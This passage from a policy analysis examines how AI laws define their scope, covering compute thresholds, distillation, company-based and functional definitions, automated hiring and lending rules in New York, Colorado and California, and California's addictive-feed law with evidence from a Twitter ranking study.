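Whether covering the two-hundredth model is over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose. If the danger comes from not yet knowing what the newest models can do, older levels of ability deserve less attention as people learn to live with them. If it comes from the abilities themselves, older models still matter, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability when a better one comes out. The legislature seems to have wanted SB 53 to address both concerns. The law defines catastrophes in absolute numbers of casualties and dollars, which fits the second view, but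 its findings refer to tracking the frontier and sparing companies behind it. On either view, Ball and Ramakrishnan's practical concern holds, because regulators have few technical experts and a longer list of models would leave them less time for each.

### Capable models below the line

Better training methods create the opposite problem. Suppose a certain ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed to reach it halves every year (an illustrative rate). Three years later, a developer can produce the same ability with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the American threshold, and have no duties under any of the American laws.

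Cheaper chips are a reason to raise a fixed compute threshold, because they push more developers above it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers train capable models with less compute. The FRONTIER Act directs the official in charge to consider both trends but only allows the official to raise the threshold. If dangerous models began to appear below the threshold, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to act. The states could do little, because the bill bars them from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of that clause.

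Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a developer get below the compute threshold without waiting for better algorithms. If the 8-billion-parameter model learns from a frontier model's answers, it can acquire much of the larger model's ability, while its own training still uses only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The law then places duties on the large model's developer but none on the small model's developer, who may be someone else. Companies mostly distill because small models are cheaper to run, so much of this avoidance of the law is unintended.

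New York's original act tried to close the gap. It also treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. The March 2026 amendment removed this clause when it aligned the definition of a frontier model with California's.

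The clause was useful but crude. The small model's own training costs about $1 million at the prices above, so coverage would have depended on whether the cost of producing the teacher's answers also counted. The clause also didn't test what the student had learned. It could have covered a costly customer-service model distilled from a frontier model while missing a cheap one that was good at chemistry. A drafter reviving the idea would do better to ask which abilities the student keeps, although that brings back the measurement problem that compute was supposed to avoid.

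A third gap is the compute a model uses after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models do better on many tasks when they use more compute to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Other leading developers soon adopted this training method.

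Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model can therefore write 100,000 tokens of reasoning with the same compute, 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, that the 400-billion-parameter model needs for 2,000. Compute used to run a model doesn't count toward a training threshold, although in California the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason does. Extra reasoning doesn't let every small model match a large one, but two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long their operators let them run.

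### What goes into the total

It is also not always clear what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a rule would have to settle, among other things, whether to count runs that crash and restart, experiments that bring no improvement, and learning that continues after release. They also ask about synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can by itself push a model over a threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates all 15 trillion training tokens for the small one, that takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model's total is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP without that compute and about 1.3 × 10^25 with it, which is above the EU's threshold. SB 53 counts computing "for the original training run", and lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes generating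 the training text. Counting it would cover much large-scale distillation without a separate clause, at least where the developer runs the teacher model itself and has the records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to differ on what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed experiments, and companies to keep models just under the threshold. They may be right, but these counting questions matter most for models near a threshold. A developer at 10^27 FLOP would still be over the threshold if it left out a failed experiment.

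### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 the choice between the two lines became a political dispute in Washington. Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

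Sacks has a point that the draft could cover start-ups, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall. The 400-billion-parameter model would be a frontier model under the draft, though it is not one in California. But most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train anything near that size. The burden on those that do would also depend on whether the law had a minimum for revenue or spending, as SB 53 does.

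Safety advocates disliked the draft for almost the opposite reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft for letting the outside evaluators who check a company's models certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent and as grave as the catastrophes in California's law. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company's head of federal affairs also said it was probably time to reconsider how grave a risk must be.

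Sacks criticized the scope definition, while the advocates criticized the government powers attached to it. According to these accounts, Anthropic's draft would have covered more models than the FRONTIER Act but given the government less power over each one.

### Regulating capabilities or companies instead

If compute is becoming a worse proxy for dangerous abilities, a law could name the abilities instead. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Others would make autonomy the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in capability-based definitions, because a company that comes under the law only once its model shows a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

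The EU's presumption deals with part of this problem. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP is covered unless it provides evidence that the model is weak, so it gains nothing by refusing to test. The developer might still choose tests that make its model look weak, and the Commission would need enough expertise to notice. But this seems a better use of compute than the American one, because a harmless developer wrongly caught by the threshold can do some paperwork to avoid being covered. The presumption doesn't apply to capable models below the threshold.

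Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of defining the models themselves. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does. Regulators can approve a drug once, by contrast, because it stays the same after it leaves the factory. The companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the criteria for coverage less often.

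Company-based rules could cover dangers that model thresholds miss. A developer might guard a valuable training method badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. No one would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training or using. A covered company could no longer avoid the rules by distilling its models, whereas SB 53 requires a risk plan only for the company's frontier models.

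One objection to a spending threshold is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with that tactic in banking and labor law, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already add up the figures of affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a $1 billion trigger would miss a small firm if methods improved enough for it to build a model that helps with bioweapons. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would need special rules even then.

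Their sample wording is also vague about which spending counts. It describes advanced AI as work on "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This combines a list of techniques with a comparison to people, both of which caused much trouble in general definitions of AI. A high spending floor makes the vagueness less harmful, since few companies spend $1 billion on anything like this, but a large company could still argue over which of its projects belong in the total.

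The FRONTIER Act is a compromise that applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and bases the extent of their obligations on their spending and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar mixture as a sensible intermediate step. California may yet move the same way, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies the policy should cover in its list of choices the state still faces.

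### An order against two models

The US government has also acted against particular models without using a compute-based definition. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 of that year to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The order applied to those two models, so nobody had to count training operations or show that the models belonged to a general class.

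An order of this kind is not over-inclusive in the usual sense, and a developer cannot escape it by training with slightly less compute. But it gives other developers no way to know whether they are next, the uncertainty that Schuett's requirement of precision is meant to prevent. Officials can use it only against models they already know about, and they can use it to punish a company they dislike. Mowshowitz thinks the government needs to be able to block a model first and argue later, but he calls this use of the power "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology.

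The FRONTIER Act would give such orders a legal basis. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a particular model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. But the power would cover only frontier models, those above 10^26 FLOP, so the Secretary could not use it against a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, however dangerous that model turned out to be.

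## Systems that predict what will happen to a person

Compute thresholds don't protect someone who loses a job offer or a loan because of a prediction, since the model behind it may be small enough to train on a laptop. A law on such decisions has to describe what the system does. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of systems that make these predictions. It defines "predictive optimization" by three criteria: the system uses machine learning, it predicts a future outcome for an individual, and someone makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction.

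Their example is college admissions. A college that admits everyone with a high enough test score and one extracurricular activity is not using predictive optimization, because people wrote the rule. A model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't predict a future event. If a model ranks high schools by how well their graduates do and the college admits students from the top-ranked schools, that doesn't qualify because the predictions are about schools rather than applicants. But a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, so that the college can admit those with high predictions, meets all three criteria.

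"Optimization" here refers to the written objective. The developer fits the rule to predict one outcome as accurately as possible, whereas a committee writing an admissions rule could also consider hardship or past unfairness.

The machine learning criterion makes this definition partly technique-based. It would cover a loan score from a logistic regression but not a hand-written formula that awards the same points. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred and say that their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system is to the definition. A blurred boundary works for scholars, but a court has to decide whether a company is covered. Their evidence also suggests that a law should drop the criterion, because they cite research in which formulas simple enough to work out by hand predicted about as well as machine learning across a range of tasks.

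### Eight systems and their proxies

To find real examples, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, including news articles about algorithms, papers from a machine learning conference and descriptions of data science competitions. They found 47 possible applications and chose eight to study closely, based on how much the decision matters to a person's life and how widely organizations use the system. For each of the eight, they list what the developer wants to know and the proxy (a measurable stand-in) that the system predicts.

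| System | What the developer wants to know | Proxy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Interview or job offer |
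| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of school | Varies, such as enrollment next fall | Offer of support |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook suicide prevention | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk | Welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Place in a program for high-risk patients |
| SCOR Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or policy lapse | Policy and price |

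Facebook's system fits the definition poorly. Its proxy is another person's assessment, so it seems closer to imitating human judgment, which the definition excludes.

### Seven flaws

Wang and colleagues argue that seven flaws recur in these systems and that better engineering cannot easily remove them. One flaw is that the proxy a system predicts can differ from what the developer cares about. ImpactPro is meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts the cost of their care. Suppose two patients are equally ill. Care for one costs $12,000 a year, while care for the other, who lives far from a clinic and rarely sees a doctor, costs $4,000. The system will rank the second patient lower even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

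Even an accurate prediction may be little help in deciding what to do. A student may be likely to leave school because of failing grades or because the family is moving, and tutoring helps only in the first case. The decision can even change the outcome. For example, a high bail amount set because of a prediction can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including the original paper's four authors, return to this gap between prediction and intervention in a later working paper.

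Many predictions are also less accurate than buyers believe. In 2017, Epic, a large health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that the tool would score a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, the same measure Poretschkin used for credit scorecards. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured 0.63, which means that it put 37 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. Epic later stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version. The case is good evidence against trusting vendors, but weaker evidence for the team's broader claim that social outcomes are inherently hard to predict, because sepsis is a biological event. COMPAS supports that claim better, because a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS,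 which had access to 137.

Accuracy can fall further when a system is used on people unlike those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan.

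People also change their behavior to suit the score (a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). Applicants fill résumés with words from the job description. A proposal to allocate kidneys using a score based on expected years of life after a transplant failed partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have ranked higher.

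Another flaw is unequal error rates between groups, which can follow from arithmetic alone. Let p be the share of a group that will reoffend, t the share of those reoffenders whom a tool flags, and v the share of its flags that are correct. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

f = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. If 500 people in the first group will reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the people who will not reoffend. If 200 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 120 of them and 80 others, so it wrongly flags 10% of the people who will not. A developer can equalize these error rates only by letting at least one of the two 60% figures differ between the groups, and choosing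 which measures to equalize is a political decision about fairness.

The last flaw is that people can rarely challenge a decision. A workable appeal needs an explanation, access to the data and staff to review the case, all of which reduce the savings that developers advertise. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly labelled 30,000 parents as fraudsters, often because of errors in the data that they could not correct. The scandal led the prime minister and the cabinet to resign.

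Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems for all seven flaws and report concrete or partial evidence for each of the 56 combinations. In their February 2023 draft, the evidence for 22 combinations comes from research on the system itself, and 12 of those 22 involve COMPAS or the Allegheny tool. For the other 34, the team relied on similar systems or its own reasoning, partly because, it says, developers are secretive. The evidence is therefore strong for these two public-sector tools and more tentative for private lending and insurance.

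### Who should have to prove what

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization should be considered illegitimate by default. At present, critics have to show that each new system causes harm. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would have to explain how the system avoids each flaw, using a list of 27 questions, and could not go ahead without satisfactory answers. Wang and colleagues would demand less where little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who is about to book a vacation.

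The best reply is that human judgment may be worse. If a court stops using a risk score, a judge still has to predict who will come back for trial, and the paper grants that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. Judges also share several of the tool's flaws. They don't see undetected crimes either, and the arithmetic that produces unequal errors applies to anyone who sorts people into risky and safe. If a judge would jail more harmless defendants than the tool does, removing the tool makes people worse off.

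The research that Wang and colleagues cite doesn't settle this comparison. One study found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than volunteers with little or no knowledge of criminal justice. That undermines the case for buying COMPAS, but it doesn't show that judges do better. Another study provides the kind of evidence a regulator needs. It found that the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than those made before the county adopted it.

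For high-stakes decisions, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the developer and the organization using the tool, since only they have the data. But they should have to show that the tool beats the realistic alternatives, not that it has no flaws. Besides unaided judgment, the alternatives include two that Wang and colleagues suggest. One is to use simple published categories, such as the age groups used for early COVID-19 vaccination, and the other is to hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

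### Spreadsheets and hiring tools in New York

Legislators have mostly regulated a broader function, with definitions that tend to cover computed scores that feed into a decision, whether or not the scores predict anything. These definitions include systems that Wang and colleagues leave out, such as software that applies a welfare agency's existing rules. Their scope also depends on how much the software has to contribute to the decision.

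In 2017, New York City set up a task force to study the automated systems that its agencies used to make decisions, but the group stalled over whether spreadsheets counted. The question was hard because one official may use a spreadsheet to add up a stationery budget while another uses the same software to rank families for housing.

Local Law 144, the city's later law on hiring tools, applies only to those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. *Null Compliance* explains that the city's rules narrow this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

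Suppose an employer gives 31% of the weight to a software score, 29% to an interview, and 20% each to experience and references. The law covers the software. If the employer instead gives the score and the interview 30% each, and never lets the score overrule the other criteria, the law no longer covers it, although hardly any hiring decisions will change. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different legal duties to their applicants.

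*Null Compliance* reports a search by students for published audits in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

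The researchers call this result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance because a missing audit may only mean that an employer is out of scope. The sample leans toward professional jobs, since most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The published audits are probably not typical either. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

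Enforcement gave employers little reason to interpret the law cautiously. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. DLA Piper reports that a later audit by the State Comptroller criticized how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining the law's scope by a system's purpose. The law would cover anything that turns data about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, however the employer built it and whatever weight the employer claims to give it. This would end the argument over 30% and 31%. The law would also cover a spreadsheet that averages three interviewers' marks, so legislators would have to decide whether such a simple tool needs a yearly audit.

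### Colorado's two definitions

Colorado has tried two approaches in two years. The first, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision", or were a "substantial factor" in one, in fields such as employment, lending and housing. A substantial factor was one that "assists in making" the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome". This definition was broad enough that the law could cover a hiring tool even if the recruiter glanced at its score and ignored it, because the score could have changed the result.

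The law covered only AI systems, however, and defined them much as the EU does, as systems that infer how to produce outputs. A hand-written loan formula would probably not have counted. The law also exempted spreadsheets and calculators unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. But a system had to be such a factor to count as high-risk, so the exemption excluded only systems that the main definition already left out.

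Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "AI system" and covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", such as a score or prediction, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. A loan score can meet this definition whether it comes from a hand-written formula, a regression or a neural network. The new definition is much closer to a purely functional one than the definition it replaced.

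The new law's exceptions still depend on how a system is built. One excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. A lender could enter its hand-written points table in a spreadsheet, have a clerk read off the total, and argue that the law doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the points came from a regression run elsewhere, because the spreadsheet itself only adds them up.

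The new test of contribution is whether the tool's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor (a "non-de minimis factor") and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen considers this somewhat narrower than the old test, which required only that the output could have changed the result. The new test is also harder to prove, because an investigator must work out what would have happened without the output.

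The law leaves out many of the systems that Wang and colleagues criticize. It exempts hospitals and other organizations under the federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except when they make employment decisions, so it usually would not apply to a sepsis tool or a health cost score. It does not cover pretrial release. It also excludes advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, so it does not apply to predictions of what someone will click on or watch.

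### California's rules

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, started with a broad definition and narrowed it. An early draft covered technology that carries out a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The governor and industry groups pressed the agency not to regulate too heavily, StateScoop reports, and it removed all references to artificial intelligence from the rules. A definition based on computation can cover more kinds of software than one based on AI, so removing the term did not by itself make the rules narrower.

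The larger change was that the final rules dropped "substantially facilitate". They cover only technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that this excludes decisions with a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

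California treats spreadsheets in the opposite way from Colorado. Its rules normally exclude them but can cover those that replace human decisions, according to an article in the National Law Review. An earlier draft of the rules gave the example of a spreadsheet that determines who gets promoted, but the final text omits it. California's duties on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's.

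### Keeping the score and adding a reviewer

A firm can often escape these definitions by keeping its scoring system and paying someone to approve the results, but whether this works depends on the wording of each law.

| Rule | How much the tool must contribute | Can a human reviewer take it out of scope? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Yes, if the score is not the main criterion and doesn't overrule other evidence |
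| Colorado, 2024 | "assists" and "is capable of altering the outcome" | Rarely |
| Colorado, 2026 | "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Only if the score doesn't affect the outcome |
| California, early draft | "substantially facilitate" or replace | Probably not, if the reviewer relied heavily on the score |
| California, final | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Yes, if the reviewer meets the conditions |

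Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants and automatically refuses the lowest 400. California's rules cover the lender. It then hires a reviewer who spends three minutes on each refusal, or 20 hours in total, and who may approve anyone. The rules no longer cover the lender if the reviewer reads each file, understands the score and considers both, but they still do if the reviewer just clicks "confirm". A refused applicant sees the same letter in either case.

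This isn't always evasion, since legislators may want firms to rely less on scores, and a good reviewer can notice that an applicant's income is missing a zero. In Allegheny County, staff often disagreed with the screening tool. But Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to trust an algorithm's prediction over a human's, and a reviewer with a quota has little time to question it.

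Even a careful reviewer can correct only some of the seven flaws. Someone who reads one patient's file may notice a wrong diagnosis but is unlikely to discover that the score measures costs instead of needs, or that it ranks one group too low. Those problems show up when someone compares many decisions. A law that exempts a tool because a person checks each case therefore fails to address the errors that person is least able to find.

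Colorado's 2026 law handles human review better. It makes review a remedy for the applicant and, as ZwillGen notes, has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for a "meaningful human review" by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and does not default to the system's output. The firm has to provide this review only where that is "commercially reasonable".

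A Colorado firm can still claim that its reviewer would have reached the same decisions without the score. The reviewer's agreement with 980 of 1,000 recommendations would not settle this, since the score may be good or the reviewer may be lazy. A better test would be to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the score and compare the results. The law lets the Attorney General write rules on material influence, including presumptions and objective indicators. One sensible presumption would be that a score affected any decision the reviewer made after seeing it.

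The Attorney General would then have to check whether firms followed the rule. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, so enforcement depends on that office. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

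## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement: California's SB 976

When a user opens a social media app, the company predicts how that person will react to different posts and uses the predictions to choose what to show. Colorado's law does not cover these predictions. In 2024 California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which forbids companies from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, are challenging the law in federal court, which required them to describe how their feeds work.

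### How a feed ranks two posts

All three companies build a feed in stages, according to the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California issued on August 5, 2026. The company first removes or demotes posts that break its rules, which leaves a pool of candidates. Models then use the user's past behavior on the platform and demographic information to predict what the user will do with each candidate. Meta's models, for example, estimate the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video. Finally, the system combines these predictions into a single score for each post and ranks the posts from highest to lowest.

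The ruling gives no formula for the score. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the predictions:

score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(comment) + w₃ × p(video completion),

where each w is a weight that the company sets. Suppose post A is a piano performance that most people watch to the end, and post B is a rant about school dress codes that fewer people finish but more people answer.

| | p(like) | p(comment) | p(video completion) | Score with weights 1, 10, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
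|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0.54 |

The rant ranks first if the company counts a comment as much as ten likes, but the piano performance does if it counts every action equally. The two posts tie when a comment counts as much as four likes, and the rant ranks first at any higher weight.

An engineer can switch between these two feeds by changing one number. The prediction models, the data and the training compute stay the same, so a technique-based definition or a compute threshold would treat the two feeds identically. The prediction models have their own written objective, which is to predict accurately, like the regression in a bank's loan score. But the weights on their predictions determine what the feed promotes, so a law that regulated feeds by what they optimize for would have to address those weights.

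Real scores have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

### What counts as an "addictive feed"

California's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* defines an addictive feed as a website or app, or part of one, that shows several items posted or shared by users and recommends, selects or prioritizes them "based, in whole or in part," on information that the user provided or that is associated with the user or the user's device. The definition does not mention engagement or algorithms, and it does not require the feed to be addictive.

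Under Health and Safety Code section 27001, a company may not provide such a feed to a minor unless a parent has given verifiable consent. Until the end of 2026, this applies only if the company actually knows that the user is a minor. The law also requires a parental control that limits the child's time on these feeds to one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit.

The definition has several exceptions. A company may use information that it doesn't keep, such as a phone's current location, if it isn't about the user's earlier interactions with posts. It may also use search terms that it doesn't keep, privacy and accessibility settings, technical facts about the device, and signals that the user is a minor. The definition also exempts private messages, the next item in an existing series from one source, and anything a company must do to comply with SB 976.

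The remaining exception probably matters most in practice. It covers items that the user "expressly and unambiguously requested", including everything from a particular creator. A company can therefore show a teenager the newest posts from the accounts she follows, as long as it doesn't rank them using other information about her. If videos play automatically, however, the same list counts as an addictive feed.

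| What a minor sees | Addictive feed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posts ranked by predicted comments, based on viewing history | Yes | Uses viewing history |
| Posts ranked by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?", based on viewing history | Yes | Uses viewing history |
| Newest posts from accounts the minor follows; videos start when tapped | No | The minor requested these creators |
| The same list; videos start by themselves | Yes | The exception does not allow autoplay |
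| The site's most-commented posts, the same for everyone | No | Uses no information about the minor |
| A streaming service's own shows, ranked to maximize viewing time | Probably not | Users did not post or share the shows |

A companion chatbot trained to keep teenagers talking would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason as the streaming service. Online shops, review sites and cloud storage services have their own exemptions.

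### Proving what goes into a feed

A definition based on information about the user is relatively easy to enforce. California's Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law, has to show what information the ranking uses but not its purpose. An investigator could open two accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, watch fifty dance videos on one and fifty football videos on the other, and compare the feeds. If one fills with dancing and the other with football, although the investigator hasn't followed or searched for anything on either account, the company is using viewing history.

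The investigator would need the weights to prove that a feed maximizes engagement, but the company keeps them on its own servers and can change them at any time. The two test accounts would not reveal the weights, because a feed that optimized for satisfaction would also show more dancing videos to the account that watched dancing videos.

The definition is also fairly precise. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, argued that "addictive feed" was a pejorative term that set no standard and that the law's many exceptions made its scope unclear. The federal appeals court for California rejected both arguments in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Nelson (2025).

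This approach is over-inclusive. The legislature was worried about overuse and its effects on mental health, and found that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third say they use it almost constantly. But the definition also appears to cover a homework site that shows a ninth-grader other students' posted algebra solutions because she entered her grade when she signed up. The site has stored information she provided, and she hasn't asked for a specific post or creator. The site needs her parent's consent unless suggestions like this are only a minor part of the service.

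The definition also treats every objective alike. A feed is covered whether its ranking weights comments heavily or not at all. If a company rebuilt its ranking around what teenagers say they want to see, it would have the same duties as before, so the law gives companies no direct reason to choose a better objective.

Meta makes a related argument in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). It says the law hinders it from demoting posts that some teenagers find upsetting but that don't break its rules, whether Meta decides to do so itself or a teenager asks for it in her settings. The claim about Meta's own decisions seems wrong. Meta can demote a kind of post for everyone without using information about anyone, and it can demote it for all minors under the exception for signals of age, as Davila also suggests in a footnote. The claim about teenagers' requests is more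 plausible. A girl who asks to see fewer posts about dieting is making a request about a topic, and the exceptions mention privacy and accessibility settings, specific posts and particular creators, but not topics.

The definition is also under-inclusive. Suppose a platform ranks posts using averages for all its users instead of predicting what each user will do. If the probabilities for posts A and B are those averages and comments have a weight of ten, the rant still comes first. Every teenager in California sees it at the top, and the law does not apply. The company is pursuing the same objective with less data, though such a feed would probably hold people's attention less well than a personalized one, which may be enough for the legislature.

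### What ranking by engagement did on Twitter

Whether the trouble comes from using personal information or from optimizing for engagement is partly an empirical question. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter in February 2023, when users could choose between a timeline ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The team recruited 806 adult users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which timeline each came from.

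Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them left people with a somewhat worse opinion of that side.

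Participants only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, rating them 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. The study's researchers had expected the ranked timeline to make participants happier and less angry, since companies test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Participants did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

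The team then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, of the roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. But it contained about as much hostility toward that side as the engagement timeline did. The researchers warn that ranking by stated preferences could strengthen people's existing views. This part of the study was exploratory, and a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

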